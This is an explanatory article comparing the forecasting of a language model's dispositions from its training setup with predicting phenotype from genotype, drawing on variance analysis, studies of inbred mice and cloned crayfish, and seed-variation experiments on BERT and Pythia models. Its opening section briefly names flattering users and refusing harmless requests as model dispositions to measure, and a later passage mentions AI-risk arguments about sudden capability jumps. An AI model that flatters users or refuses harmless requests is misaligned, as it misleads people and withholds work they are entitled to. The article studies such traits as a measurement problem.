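# Predicting a trained model's dispositions from its training setup, compared with predicting phenotype from genotype

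## Genotype, phenotype and what they stand for in a trained model

Predicting a trained model's dispositions from its training setup means stating, before training begins, how the finished AI model will tend to behave. Developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, choose a body of text, a network design and a training procedure, run the procedure for days or months, and then test the resulting model. Its behaviour needs predicting because they do not write it line by line. Geneticists face a comparable problem. An organism's genes strongly influence what it becomes, but a biologist with the complete DNA sequence of a fertilised egg cannot determine from the sequence alone what the adult will be like. Geneticists have worked on this problem for more than a century, and some of their concepts and several of their mistakes carry over to machine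 learning.

### How a training run works

A language model is a neural network, a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values called weights. It takes in text and returns a probability for each word or word fragment that might come next. The weights start out random, so the first predictions are useless. The training program then improves them by a method called gradient descent. It gives the network a batch of text, computes how badly the network predicted it (the loss), calculates how a small change in each weight would alter the loss, and slightly adjusts every weight in the direction that lowers it. After enough repetitions, the network writes fluent prose.

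Commercial models are trained in several stages, each starting from the weights produced by the previous one. Pretraining uses general text and takes most of the computing power. Midtraining continues on a smaller, selected body of text, such as mathematics or code. Post-training then turns the text predictor into an assistant. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model learns to imitate example responses, and in direct preference optimization (DPO), it learns from pairs of responses, one marked as preferred and the other as rejected. Developers also use reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers and the training program strengthens whatever led to a high score.

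The training setup is everything that the developer fixes before a run starts: the data, the objective (the quantity that training pushes up or down), the architecture, the hyperparameters (settings such as the size of each nudge) and the starting model. The setup alone does not settle the outcome. A random number generator supplies the initial weights and shuffles the data, and the developer starts that generator from a number, the seed. One can write the whole process as

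*weights = T(setup, seed)*

where *T* is the training procedure; the weights in turn fix how likely the model is to give any particular answer to a prompt. *Hyper-Representations* (2024), a study of large collections of trained networks, describes the consequence: with the same dataset and architecture, different random starting points lead to different final weights. Even the same seed may not give the same model twice. *GSLM2* (2026), which concerns models of spoken language, notes that fixing the seed controls the initial weights and the order of the data but does not guarantee an identical run. Parallel hardware, for example, can add the same numbers in a different order, and tiny rounding differences then grow.

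### Dispositions and how researchers measure them

A disposition is a stable tendency to behave in a certain way across a range of situations, such as flattering users or refusing harmless requests because they sound dangerous. Dispositions differ from capabilities, which are what a model can do at its best. A single answer is not enough to reveal a disposition. Chatbots normally pick each word partly at random, so the same question can get a frank reply one time and a flattering one the next. A tendency that appears in conversations about poetry may also be absent from conversations about tax.

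To measure flattery, a researcher might write 200 prompts in which a user shows off mediocre work, sample ten answers to each, and have a judge score all 2,000 answers from 0 to 100. The judge is often another language model with written instructions, and the researcher checks a subset of its scores against human ratings. The average score is the model's trait score. If the scores of single answers have a standard deviation of 25 points, the average over *n* independent answers has a standard error of 25/√*n*, or 2.5 points for 100 answers and 0.25 for 10,000. With only 100 answers per model, two models with the same true score can easily differ by two or three points. More sampling does not remove the judge's own errors, such as a bias toward long answers.

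### Johannsen's beans and Alberch's map

The Danish plant physiologist Wilhelm Johannsen introduced "genotype" and "phenotype" in a 1909 textbook. Biologists today mostly use "genotype" for an organism's inherited genetic material and "phenotype" for its observable traits, including behaviour, but usage is loose. Dietrich and DiMarco (2026), in *The Genotype/Phenotype Distinction*, cite a survey that found seven meanings of "genotype" and five of "phenotype".

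Johannsen used "phenotype" in a more statistical sense than the modern one. The Embryo Project Encyclopedia's *Wilhelm Johannsen's Genotype-Phenotype Distinction* describes his experiments with barley and beans. The beans were largely self-fertilising, so he could raise "pure lines" whose offspring closely resembled each other. Beans within a pure line still differed in length, but they clustered around a centre, which he called the phenotype. A mixed population also had a single broad distribution with one centre, but within it he found five pure lines, each with its own centre, and he attributed the gaps between those centres to differences in genes. In this older sense, a phenotype belongs to a whole line of plants, not to any one plant. This closely parallels training, where a setup yields a spread of models, one for each seed, with a centre that no individual model need match.

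In a 1991 paper, the biologist Pere Alberch named the relation between genotype and phenotype the genotype–phenotype map. Many genotypes can lead to the same phenotype, and a single genotype can lead to several, depending on the environment and on developmental noise, meaning differences that neither the genes nor the measured environment explain. Alberch's map also has regions separated by boundaries. A small change in the underlying parameters leaves the trait unchanged well inside a region, but a change of the same size near a boundary can alter the outcome of development.

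### Rival ways of carrying the terms over

Researchers do not agree on what should count as the genotype of a trained model. One candidate is the training setup, which makes training the counterpart of development. In *Nothing makes sense in deep learning, except in the light of evolution*, Kaznatcheev and Kording (2022) use "development" for everything that turns the written description of an algorithm into a trained model, and they define the phenotype of a classifier (a network that sorts inputs into categories) as its input–output behaviour. The weights are then something like the growing body. In *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI*, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes similarly matches the human genome to the repository of training code, learning within a lifetime to training, and adult thought and behaviour to the trained agent. The AI alignment researcher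 Alex Turner has used the same correspondence to argue that genes cannot directly wire in a fear of death, because the concept of death forms only through learning and at no predictable place in the brain. Similarly, a programmer who writes training code cannot say in advance where a network will store its concept of a tree.

Practitioners have adopted parts of this vocabulary. In *Evaluating a Novel Neuroevolution and Neural Architecture Search System* (2025), the genotype is a list of eight settings and the phenotype is the network a program builds from them. *Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) follows the internal structure of a small language model through training, as an embryologist would follow an embryo, and finds that the boundaries between stages fall at slightly different points in four runs with different seeds.

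A training setup matches a genotype poorly in at least three ways. The training data is the most awkward, because an animal's experiences come from its environment and not from its genome. Viteri's *Nature < Nurture for AIs* accordingly counts the data and the training procedure as nurture, and only things like gradient descent and the transformer architecture as nature. Second, a genome is far too small to list the position and type of every cell in a body, whereas the training text of a large language model usually takes up much more storage than the weights. Third, post-training starts from a model that has already been through one or more rounds of "development", whereas an animal doesn't inherit what its mother's brain has learned.

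The weights are a second candidate for the genotype, with the network's activity or behaviour as the phenotype. *Geometric framework for biological evolution* (2026) explicitly matches weights and biases to the genotype and the states of the neurons to the phenotype. *LLM DNA* (2025) uses the analogy more loosely. It assigns each model a compact "DNA" that represents the model's function, and proves, under its definitions, that fine-tuning within a bounded shift leaves the DNA similar and that models with similar DNA behave similarly. It calls the second property "genetic determinism", but the property is less surprising than that name suggests, because the DNA is already a summary of function.

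Biologists have also used ideas from machine learning to describe the genome. *The Genomic Code* (Mitchell and Cheney, 2024) compares the genome to the inside of a variational autoencoder, a network that learns to compress images into a short list of numbers, called latent variables, and to generate new images from such a list. Evolution corresponds to the encoder, development to the decoder, and the new organism to the generated image. Mitchell and Cheney reject the popular comparison to a blueprint because stretches of DNA do not correspond to parts of the body in the way that parts of a blueprint correspond to parts of a house. The autoencoder comparison explains why one gene can affect many traits and why genetically identical animals come out slightly different. Its main defect, which Mitchell and Cheney acknowledge, is that an autoencoder's decoder is ready-made, while an embryo has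 to build the machinery that reads its genome as it develops. Building that machinery also changes which parts of the genome are readable.

Treating the weights as the genotype is not very useful to a developer who wants a forecast. Once the weights exist, anyone who has them can run the model and observe its behavior. The step that is hard to predict comes earlier, from the training setup to the weights, and this version of the analogy leaves it out. The analogy is better suited to theoretical work on how many different weight settings produce the same function.

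Evolution offers a further set of comparisons. Buckman, in *Gradient Descent Is Not Learning, But Evolution*, takes gradient descent itself to be the counterpart of natural selection, and there is mathematics to support this. Under certain assumptions the expected change in a trait follows the gradient of fitness, that is, the direction in which fitness rises most steeply. The *Geometric framework* has an equation of this type,

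*dx̄/dt = G · ∂F/∂x̄*

in which *x̄* is the population's average traits, *F* is fitness and *G* describes the geometry of trait space; with the loss as negative fitness, this has the form of a gradient-based learning rule. Some writers on AI risk lean heavily on the comparison. Evolution "trained" humans to reproduce, they argue, and humans ended up wanting other things.

Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, disputes a related use of the analogy, the prediction that AI abilities will jump suddenly during training as human abilities did once culture took off. Evolution alters genes, the genes shape a learning process, and the learning process shapes the mind. Pope conservatively estimates that a brain makes about 1.2 billion updates in a 20-year generation, after which evolution takes one small step and nearly everything the animal learned is lost. Human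 abilities jumped because culture let people pass on what they had learned. Ordinary AI training has no such bottleneck, because gradient descent adjusts the network directly and keeps the result. The objection is persuasive on the point relevant here, that evolution acts on a mind only through a genome and a lifetime of learning, while training acts on the network itself. Byrnes reaches a similar view by a different argument, in which the engineers who write the code play the role of evolution.

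Kaznatcheev and Kording instead apply evolution to the research field as a whole. They treat each year's conference papers as a generation. Algorithms vary, later papers inherit traits from earlier ones, and some traits spread while others die out, as when one function used inside neural networks (ReLU) displaced another (tanh). *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) applies similar thinking to about two million models on the sharing platform Hugging Face and concludes that mutation there is "fast and directed", unlike mutation in the simple textbook account of biology. Kaznatcheev and Kording concede that their account is qualitative, that nobody has identified the "genes" of an algorithm, and that the evolving unit might be the scientist rather than the paper. Their account is compatible with the developmental one, because setups evolve from paper to paper and each setup develops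 into a model when someone trains it.

From here on, genotype means the training setup, development means the training run, developmental noise means whatever the seed changes, and phenotype means the behaviour of the finished model. The genotype therefore includes the training data, which differs from Viteri's usage and from the usual practice in biology. Data is included because it is one of the things a developer chooses before the run, and the question is how much follows from those choices.

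### Shares of variance

Trained models differ from each other for several reasons at once. Geneticists and machine learning researchers both use analysis of variance to separate these reasons. It adds up the squared distances of all scores from their mean and splits the total into a part associated with a known factor and a remainder. For example, a developer could train three models on dataset A and three on dataset B, changing only the seed within each group, and then measure some trait in all six.

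| | Seed 1 | Seed 2 | Seed 3 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dataset A | 10 | 12 | 14 | 12 |
| Dataset B, wide contrast | 30 | 32 | 34 | 32 |
| Dataset B, narrow contrast | 12 | 14 | 16 | 14 |

With the wide contrast, the overall mean is 22 and each dataset's mean lies 10 points from it, so over six runs the squared distances sum to 6 × 10² = 600. Within the datasets, four runs lie 2 points from their own group's mean, which adds 4 × 2² = 16. Data therefore accounts for 600/616 of the total, or about 97%. With the narrow contrast, the overall mean is 13, each dataset's mean lies 1 point from it, and data's share drops to 6/22, or about 27%. The seeds scatter the scores equally in both cases, so the share falls only because the two datasets differ less.

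Heritability is the same kind of fraction, with genes in place of datasets: the share of a trait's variance in a given population that goes with genetic differences. Twin studies and genome studies both estimate it. The best-known criticism of such estimates comes from the geneticist Richard Lewontin. Lewontin (2006), in *The analysis of variance and the analysis of causes*, a reprint of an article from 1974, writes the usual model as

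*Y − μ = (G − μ) + (E − μ) + GE + e*

Here *Y* is an individual's score and *μ* is the population mean. *G* is the average score of everyone with the same genotype, *E* is the average of everyone in the same environment, *GE* is the part that depends on the particular combination, and *e* is the rest, including measurement error and developmental noise. Every term is in units of the trait. A small environmental term can therefore mean that the trait is insensitive to the environment or that the environment hardly varied in the population studied, and the calculation does not distinguish the two. Lewontin calls the result a "local analysis", valid for the genotypes and environments present in that population.

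A highly heritable trait is not necessarily hard to change. Phenylketonuria is a genetic disorder, yet a special diet from birth prevents most of the damage. Similarly, across a set of training runs, pretraining data could account for nearly all the variance in a trait that a few hundred fine-tuning examples could reverse, if none of the runs included such examples.

Lewontin preferred to study the norm of reaction, which lists the phenotype for each combination of genotype and environment. Macmillan's *The norm of reaction concept* illustrates it with a classic experiment in which botanists took three cuttings from each of seven plants and grew one of each at low, medium and high elevation. The order of heights at one elevation did not persist at the others, so there was no general answer to which plant had the genes for tallness. The same can happen with datasets. For example, small models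 might average 12 on dataset A and 32 on dataset B, while large models average 32 on A and 12 on B. A developer who trains only small models, with the seed scatter from the table, will attribute 97% of the variance to the data. One who trains both sizes in equal numbers will find that the dataset's average effect is zero, because switching datasets changes the score by 20 points in opposite directions for the two sizes, and the analysis counts this as an interaction between dataset and model size.

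Lewontin adds that holding one cause constant can even increase the total variance, if it is held at a value where the other causes have the most effect. Later writers have mostly built on the argument. Shen and Feldman (2022), in *Diversity and its causes*, defend it as part of Lewontin's wider case against biological determinism. The philosopher Northcott goes further, arguing that the analysis of variance is ill-suited to measuring the strength of causes at all. AI developers face the same difficulty, but less severely than human geneticists, who cannot assign people to genomes or upbringings. A developer can train models with the missing combinations of causes and fill in the norm of reaction, as far as the budget allows.

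In published decompositions, the share of variance attributed to each factor can change greatly with what is measured. *GSLM2* trains a speech encoder and then a language model on the encoder's output, varying the seed of each stage. Assuming the two stages do not interact, the encoder stage accounts for about 67% of the variance on one benchmark and 98% on another. *Parameter-Efficient Adaptation of Large Language Models to a Low-Resource Agglutinative Language* (2026) compares 15 runs that adapt models to Bashkir, a Turkic language. For perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text, the adaptation method explains 73% of the variance, architecture 54% and the seed 13%, though with so few runs the figure for architecture was not statistically significant. These shares add up to 140%, which can happen when each factor is analysed separately and the combinations are unevenly represented,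 so that some variance is counted under more than one factor. For whether the model answers in the right language, architecture explains more than the method, at 81% compared with 27%.

### What a prediction can be about

The choice of runs also affects how good a forecast looks. A forecaster who knows the true mean for each dataset in the table could predict that mean for every run with that dataset. The forecasts and outcomes would correlate at 0.99 with the wide contrast and 0.52 with the narrow one, even though the errors are the same in both cases, with two runs exactly right and four off by 2 points.

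Predicting a model's behaviour can also mean different things. One is predicting which traits will shift within a run, for instance that a certain fine-tune will raise flattery a great deal and refusals slightly. Another is comparing setups, such as predicting whether dataset A or dataset B will produce the more flattering model on average. A third is predicting the result of one particular run, with its particular seed, such as the model a developer is about to release.

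A high correlation on one of these tasks does not imply a high correlation on the others. Suppose that almost any fine-tune on chat data raises flattery by about 20 points and refusals by 5, and lowers profanity by 15. Someone who has memorised those three numbers will match the pattern of shifts in run after run without looking at a dataset, but cannot tell which of two datasets produces more flattery. Even a forecaster who ranks the datasets perfectly may give the same forecast for all three seeds of dataset A, and so cannot tell the run that scores 10 from the run that scores 14. A small error on single runs does not guarantee a useful comparison either. In the narrow case, a forecaster who answers "13" every time is never off by more than 3 points but cannot distinguish A from B.

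*Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) reports on a 35-billion-parameter model fine-tuned to reason in Greek, in which some traits varied widely with the random seed and others barely changed. The average benchmark score was 76.2 with one seed and 68.7 with another. On logic problems the scores were 56.2 and 35.6, and the share of responses that never gave an answer in the requested form rose from 10% to 41%. Across three seeds, this variation exceeded the effect of every change of data or recipe that the researchers tried. Yet under all three seeds the model reasoned in Greek throughout, and the average length of its reasoning stayed between 132 and 152 words. The model is a sparse mixture of experts, which activates only part of the network for each word, and the researchers leave open whether this amplifies the effect of the seed. A forecast that the model would reason in Greek would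 have been correct for every run, but a developer who trained each recipe only once could easily have ranked the recipes in the wrong order on logic score.

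## Genetically identical animals that behave differently

Biologists can also hold the "setup" fixed, by raising genetically identical animals in the same conditions. The remaining differences between the animals are developmental noise, the counterpart of the differences between training runs that use different seeds. Johannsen already believed that chance events could make genetically identical plants differ. In 1920 the American geneticist Sewall Wright estimated the size of this effect from the patches of colour on guinea pigs from inbred families. He attributed about 3% of the variation to heredity, 5% to the environment and 92% to "developmental irregularities", according to Vogt's (2015) review, *Stochastic developmental variation, an epigenetic source of phenotypic diversity*.

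### Inbred mice and cloned crayfish

Klaus Gärtner spent some 20 years studying why laboratory rats and mice vary. *Reduced levels of two modifiers of epigenetic gene silencing*, a study of noise in mice, summarises his results. Inbreeding and standardised husbandry did not significantly reduce variation in traits such as body weight, and moving animals into the wild did not increase it. Gärtner estimated that the environment after birth explained only 20 to 30% of the range of body weights in inbred mice, and called the other 70 to 80% the "third component". *The presence of bifurcations as a ‘third component of individual differences’* (2012), a commentary on this work, points out that some leftover variation is unsurprising, because no experimenter controls everything. The leftover variation was surprising because it was so large and changed so little when Gärtner changed the conditions.

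Marbled crayfish allow a cleaner test because they are all female and their unfertilised eggs develop into genetic copies of the mother. For *Production of different phenotypes from the same genotype in the same environment* (2008), Vogt and colleagues bred several hundred from a single founder and fed them one kind of pellet, always in excess. All 21 animals whose DNA they checked had the same variants at two genetic markers. *The methylome of the marbled crayfish* describes later whole-genome sequencing, which showed that the world population is one clone with negligible genetic variation.

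Eight sisters from one clutch shared an aquarium for life:

| Sister | First eggs (day) | Young produced by day 430 | Age at death (days) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 157 | 219 | 437 |
| 2 | 160 | 66 | 626* |
| 3 | 168 | 153 | 610 |
| 4 | 183 | 73 | 571 |
| 5 | 315 | 92 | 910 |
| 6 | 328 | 52 | 568 |
| 7 | 500 | 0 | 626* |
| 8 | 531 | 0 | 626* |

*Killed by the researchers for tissue samples.

In another group, the heaviest animal weighed about 20 times as much as the lightest on day 164. Crayfish that grew up alone also differed, so competition cannot explain all of the variation. Some moulted in the morning and others at night, and some always rested on their backs. Every animal had a unique colour pattern.

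Body measurements were far more uniform. Among 182 juveniles, shell length and the numbers of smell and taste organs varied by only about 5% between clutch-mates at the same stage of growth. Older juveniles have many more smell organs, so this unexplained scatter is about 4% of the variance in smell organs across all five growth stages. Without the differences between stages, it is about 45%. The rest comes from differences between clutches, which were also genetically identical to one another. Vogt finds a similar pattern across animals generally, with the least noise in body measurements and the most in behaviour and life-history traits such as lifespan.

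### How small differences begin and grow

Some of the first differences arise inside single cells. A cell may hold only a few copies of a molecule that switches a gene on, so chance collisions affect when the gene becomes active. When the cell divides, one daughter may get more copies than the other. Cells can also limit the effects of this randomness. *Reduced levels of two modifiers of epigenetic gene silencing* compared mice that had less of two gene-silencing proteins with normal littermates from the same cage, and found more random variation in the mutants.

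Chance also affects how neurons connect. *A neurodevelopmental origin of behavioral individuality in the Drosophila visual system* (Linneweber, Andriatsilavo and colleagues, 2020) traces one difference in behaviour to its source in the brain. The researchers put single fruit flies in an arena between two unreachable black stripes. The flies walked back and forth, some in a nearly straight line and others along a wide, meandering path. Flies largely kept their style from day to day (correlations of 0.74 to 0.77) but did not pass it on to their offspring. From a group of 84 flies, the researchers bred the three pairs with the straightest paths and the three with the widest, and the two sets of offspring behaved alike. Flies from inbred lines varied at least as much as ordinary flies.

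Part of the explanation was a cluster of visual neurons, each of which grows into one of two regions on the opposite side of the brain. Neighbouring cells inhibit each other as they take on one role or the other, so a small chance lead can determine which role each cell takes. The wiring therefore differs between flies, and between the left and right sides of one brain. Across 103 flies, those with more asymmetric wiring walked straighter (the correlation between asymmetry and path width was −0.67). The researchers had compared 36 measures of behaviour with 37 of anatomy, which raises the risk of a chance correlation, but they also tested the link experimentally. Silencing the neurons removed the correlation, and inducing asymmetry made flies orient better. A brain scan would therefore have helped to predict a fly's path in a way that its genome would not.

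Small differences can grow by compounding. A crayfish that gains about 1.8% more per day than a sister of the same starting weight will be about 20 times as heavy as her after 164 days. Feedback can widen the gap further. Vogt and colleagues put size-matched sisters in groups of five in tanks without shelters. Over 34 days a hierarchy formed, and the dominant animals grew much faster than the others even though all had unlimited food. Hierarchies this pronounced did not form in tanks with shelters.

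Mice diverge in a similar way. Freund and colleagues put 40 inbred females in a large, multi-level enclosure for three months, in a 2013 study that Science in the Classroom's *New neurons stand out from the crowd* reprints with notes. Each mouse carried a radio tag, and 20 antennas recorded where it went. The researchers computed each animal's "roaming entropy",

*H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ*

where *pᵢ* is the probability of finding the mouse at antenna *i*. A mouse that never leaves one spot scores zero, and one that spreads its time evenly over the whole enclosure gets the highest score. The researchers added up each mouse's scores over four successive periods, and the variance of this running total rose 22-fold between the first period and the last.

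Part of that rise is expected because the scores are cumulative. If every mouse had kept gaining or losing ground at its initial rate, its distance from the average would have quadrupled and the variance would have risen 16-fold. But a mouse's first score did not significantly predict how fast its total grew afterwards, so most of the final differences seem to have emerged during the experiment. Mice that roamed more widely also had more new neurons in the hippocampus, a brain region involved in memory (*r* = 0.46). *What Is Adult Hippocampal Neurogenesis Good for?* acknowledges that it is still unclear how far the new neurons cause the individual differences. A follow-up study, *Selective increases in inter-individual variability in response to environmental enrichment* (Körholz, Zocher and colleagues, 2018), compared 40 mice in an enriched environment with 40 in standard housing and found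 that enrichment increased the variability of some traits but not others.

A difference between two animals on one day may also be temporary. *Lifetime development of behavioural phenotype in the house mouse* describes 40 inbred mice that took the same five-minute activity test at 85 and 120 days of age, under strictly standardised conditions. The first result explained only 13% of the variance in the second. The figure for the flies' paths was over 50%, but those tests were only days apart.

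### Canalization

Some traits turn out much the same despite disturbances because their development is buffered. The British biologist Conrad Waddington called this buffering canalization, and pictured development as a ball rolling down a landscape of valleys. A ball nudged up the side of a valley rolls back down, but where the valley forks, an equally small nudge can send it permanently into a different branch. On Alberch's map, a canalized trait lies well inside a region, and a fork is a boundary. The 2012 commentary on Gärtner proposes that such forks, or bifurcations, are the source of the third component.

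The numbers of sense organs on a crayfish's left and right sides usually differed by no more than about 3%. In one crayfish that Vogt and colleagues followed through successive moults, the side with more smell organs switched twice, which suggests that growth corrects an imbalance once it becomes too large.

The strength of buffering depends on genes and environment. Waddington thought that buffering weakens when conditions differ radically from those to which a species has adapted. Geneticists in the 1950s also noticed that inbred mice can respond more variably than hybrids of two inbred lines, even though these hybrids are also genetically uniform. Klingenberg (2019), in *Phenotypic Plasticity, Developmental Instability, and Robustness*, treats the sources of variation as interacting, so that one can change how strongly development responds to another. If inbreeding weakens buffering, experiments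 on inbred animals may overstate the noise in ordinary populations.

### Noise or unmeasured environment

In most of these experiments, researchers infer noise from the variation left after they subtract what they can explain, and this remainder may include environmental differences that nobody recorded. Vogt and colleagues concede that they could not exclude tiny differences in the crayfish's surroundings, and they count any effects of these as developmental variation. *A reaction norm perspective on reproducibility* argues that standardisation removes the few large environmental factors but leaves many small ones, which might still account for most of the variation among inbred mice. Maternal care is a plausible example. *Natural variations in maternal behavior shape anxiety and hippocampal neurogenesis in offspring* found that ordinary differences in maternal care among inbred mice correlated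 with differences in the pups' behaviour. Freund's mice came from many litters, so maternal care could have caused some of their early differences.

The best-known evidence that standardisation misses some influences on behaviour comes from Crabbe, Wahlsten and Dudek (1999), in *Genetics of mouse behavior*. They tested eight strains of mice, one of them with a disabled gene, on six behaviours at the same time in Portland, Albany and Edmonton. They used the same apparatus and protocols and matched many other conditions. The strains differed markedly on every behaviour, and the strong differences generally held in all three laboratories, but for some tests the size of the difference depended on the laboratory. *Moderate Neonatal Stress Decreases Within-Group Variation in Behavioral, Immune and HPA Responses* describes one case in which mice lacking a serotonin receptor were more active than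 normal mice on a raised maze in Portland, tended to be less active in Albany, and did not differ in Edmonton. This is Lewontin's interaction between genotype and environment, and a geneticist with data only from Portland would have predicted the wrong direction for Albany.

Differences between laboratories account for only part of the variation. In a later partial replication, differences between animals within the same group accounted for about 60% of it. The hidden factors are also hard to average out. *Using mice from different breeding sites fails to improve replicability of results* reports that mixing animals from several breeders did not make a single laboratory's findings more replicable.

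Human twin studies have the same difficulty. Researchers call the remainder the "non-shared environment", and for behavioural traits it almost always exceeds half the variance. Davey Smith (2011), in *Epidemiology, epigenetics and the ‘Gloomy Prospect’*, notes that it also includes measurement error, and that the specific influences researchers have measured typically explain only about 3% of the variation. The psychologists Robert Plomin and Denise Daniels had raised the possibility that the rest is mostly chance, which they called a "gloomy prospect" because it would probably be a dead end for research.

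Comparing the two sides of one animal avoids much of the problem, because both sides have the same genes, mother, food and cage. The crayfish's colour patterns and the flies' wiring still differ between left and right, so at least some of the noise must arise inside the animal. For traits with no left and right, such as body weight, it is harder to separate chance from hidden environmental causes. The distinction matters for prediction because better records could make a hidden environmental cause predictable but would not help with chance events inside cells.

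### Variation as a hedge

Vogt argues that developmental noise, which researchers have mostly regarded as a nuisance, can also be a form of bet-hedging, because if a genotype produces a range of phenotypes around a well-adapted one, some individuals are more likely to survive when conditions change. Lachi, Huang and colleagues explored this idea with a computational model in *Stochastic Wiring of Cell Types Enhances Fitness by Generating Phenotypic Variability*. A full list of the connections in a human brain would take at least 10¹⁵ bits, but the genome holds roughly 10⁹, so the genome in their model specifies only the average strength and the spread of connections between types of neuron. Each brain is a random sample from that distribution.

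They drew 100 brains from one such genome and tested them on a simulated four-legged body, first with normal legs and then with longer ones. The brains differed widely in how well they controlled each body, so a change that some handled badly could suit others. On average, the sampled brains also did better than a single brain built from the average connections. In image-recognition tests, however, random wiring beat a deterministic alternative only when the genome had to compress the wiring heavily. The evidence from real animals is thinner. Vogt and colleagues had no evidence that any of the differences between the crayfish were adaptive, and having no young at 430 days, as one sister did, does not look like an obvious advantage.

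### The ceiling on prediction from genes

Suppose that genes, environment and noise contribute independently to a trait, with variances *V_G*, *V_E* and *V_N*. A perfect forecast from genes alone can then correlate with the outcomes at no more than

*r_max = √(V_G / (V_G + V_E + V_N))*

For the guinea pigs' spots, the limit calculated from Wright's percentages is √0.03, or about 0.17. Perfect knowledge of the environment as well would raise it only to √0.08, or about 0.28. Like heritability, these limits apply only to the population studied.

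Group averages are easier to predict than individual outcomes. Davey Smith describes a woman who turned 100 after smoking for 93 years. Nobody could have predicted that she would live so long, but such luck averages out over a large group, so a cause that predicts poorly for individuals can still explain differences between populations.

Within a clone, *V_G* is zero, so genes can't be used to predict any of the differences between its members. They can still be used to predict what the members have in common. For example, every marbled crayfish so far has been marbled, though no two have had the same pattern. How useful such predictions are depends on the trait. The clone's average number of smell organs at a given stage of growth is usually within a few percent of the number in a new crayfish, but an estimate of its adult weight could be off several-fold.

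## Language models trained again with only the random seed changed

Models trained from one setup with different seeds are the machine-learning counterpart of clones. In an early experiment of this kind, *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together* (McCoy, Min and Linzen, 2019) fine-tuned BERT, a language model from Google, 100 times on the same set of sentence pairs. For each pair, the model had to decide whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. All runs began from the same pretrained weights, so the seed determined only the initial weights of a small added output layer and the order of the training examples.

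On ordinary held-out sentence pairs, all 100 models scored between 83.6% and 84.8%. The researchers also tested whether the models took the shortcut of assuming that one sentence implies another whenever the two share the same words. For example, "the doctor visited the lawyer" does not imply "the lawyer visited the doctor". On pairs with the subject and object swapped in this way, accuracy ranged from 0.0% to 66.2%. A forecast of 84% on the ordinary pairs would have been within a point for every model, but any single forecast on the swapped pairs would have missed at least one model by 33 points or more.

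McCoy and colleagues suggest that the training loss has many local minima, points where no small change in the weights improves the fit. They expect a network with a weak inductive bias, or little built-in preference among solutions that fit the data equally well, to settle in any of them. According to *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023), later work on the same 100 models found that those that handled the word-overlap sentences and those that failed on them lie in separate basins of the loss landscape, much as Waddington's ball can come to rest in different valleys.

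This problem is usually called underspecification, a term from *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020). A training setup is underspecified if it can produce many models that do equally well on held-out data similar to the training data but behave differently on other data. Developers therefore can't distinguish these models by the standard check, a held-out test score. They can often reduce underspecification by adding data that penalises a shortcut the models use, but they have to discover the shortcut first.

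### Fifty pretraining runs

*PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) varies the seed from the start of pretraining, whereas the BERT experiment varied only the fine-tuning. It adds 45 runs to Pythia, a family of openly published language models, using nine new seeds at each of five sizes from 14 million to 410 million parameters (weights). With the original runs, that makes ten per size. Every run trained for 143,000 steps on the same 300 billion tokens (words or word fragments) of English text. The seed set the initial weights and the contents of each batch.

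For a given size, accuracy on multiple-choice tests was generally consistent across seeds. The individual answers were less so. Van der Wal and colleagues measured agreement between two models with Cohen's kappa,

*κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)*

where *p_o* is the share of questions on which the models give the same answer and *p_e* is the share expected by chance. Kappa peaked at about 0.7 after 1,000 steps, perhaps because all the models were still choosing the same wrong default answer. It fell to about 0.5 by step 10,000 and stayed there. If two models would agree by chance on 25% of four-option questions, a kappa of 0.5 means that they agree on 62.5%. Models this small guess at many questions, which probably explains part of the disagreement.

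The models' internal representations were also similar across seeds. The researchers trained small classifiers, called probes, to read seven kinds of linguistic information, such as parts of speech and sentiment, from these representations. The probes did about equally well for every seed, and the information became readable at about the same point in training.

The tests for gender stereotypes came closest to measuring a disposition, and their results varied widely between seeds. The researchers attribute this to small benchmarks and poor test items rather than to real differences between the models. That is plausible, but if so, the experiment does not show how much the seed affects stereotyping.

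Only two of the 50 runs were outliers, seeds 3 and 4 at the largest size. Their loss spiked during training and their accuracy dropped suddenly. The same two seeds gave ordinary results at the four smaller sizes, so nobody could have predicted the outliers from their seed numbers alone.

The researchers looked for warning signs by computing statistics of the weights at each checkpoint, such as their overall size and variance. They then fitted a hidden Markov model, which sorts a series of measurements into a few underlying states. The normal runs passed through five states in order. The outliers entered one of the states too early, didn't move on to the next as usual, and later returned to earlier states. They departed from the normal sequence long before their test scores fell.

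For the 410-million-parameter models, the number of checkpoints a run spent in each state explained 99% of the variance in final accuracy, but the method needed at least 120,000 of the 143,000 training steps, or 84% of the compute, to predict reliably. The 99% figure also comes from only ten runs, two of which were outliers. At 160 million parameters, where no run went wrong, the same method explained 3%. States learned from the runs at 31, 70 or 160 million parameters worked almost as well on the largest models, which suggests that failing runs look similar at different model sizes.

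### How the runs drift apart and come back together

Accuracy is a coarse way to compare models. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, compared the full set of probabilities that the Pythia models assign to the next token. Their measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

*KL(p‖q) = Σ p(w) log [p(w) / q(w)]*

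where *p(w)* and *q(w)* are the probabilities that two models give to token *w* in the same context. It is zero if the models agree exactly, and it grows as *q* gives less probability to tokens that *p* favours. Convergence is the negative of this divergence, averaged over pairs of seeds and over contexts. The researchers used five seeds at each size and 4,662 tokens of held-out text, and found four phases:

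| Phase | Training steps | What the models do |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0 to 16 | Give every token about the same probability |
| Sharp convergence | 16 to 256 | Learn how common each token is |
| Sharp divergence | 256 to 2,000 | Start to use context, each in its own way |
| Slow reconvergence | 2,000 onward | Become more alike again, if they are large enough |

The third phase is surprising because the loss falls throughout training, so the models move apart while each gets closer to the true distribution. For example, suppose four words can come next, with true probabilities of 0.4, 0.4, 0.1 and 0.1. Two untrained models both give each word 0.25, so the divergence between them is zero, and the true distribution's divergence from each is 0.19 (using natural logarithms). After some training, one model gives 0.55, 0.25, 0.1 and 0.1, and the other gives 0.25, 0.55, 0.1 and 0.1. The true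 distribution's divergence from each has dropped to 0.06, but the divergence between the models has risen to 0.24.
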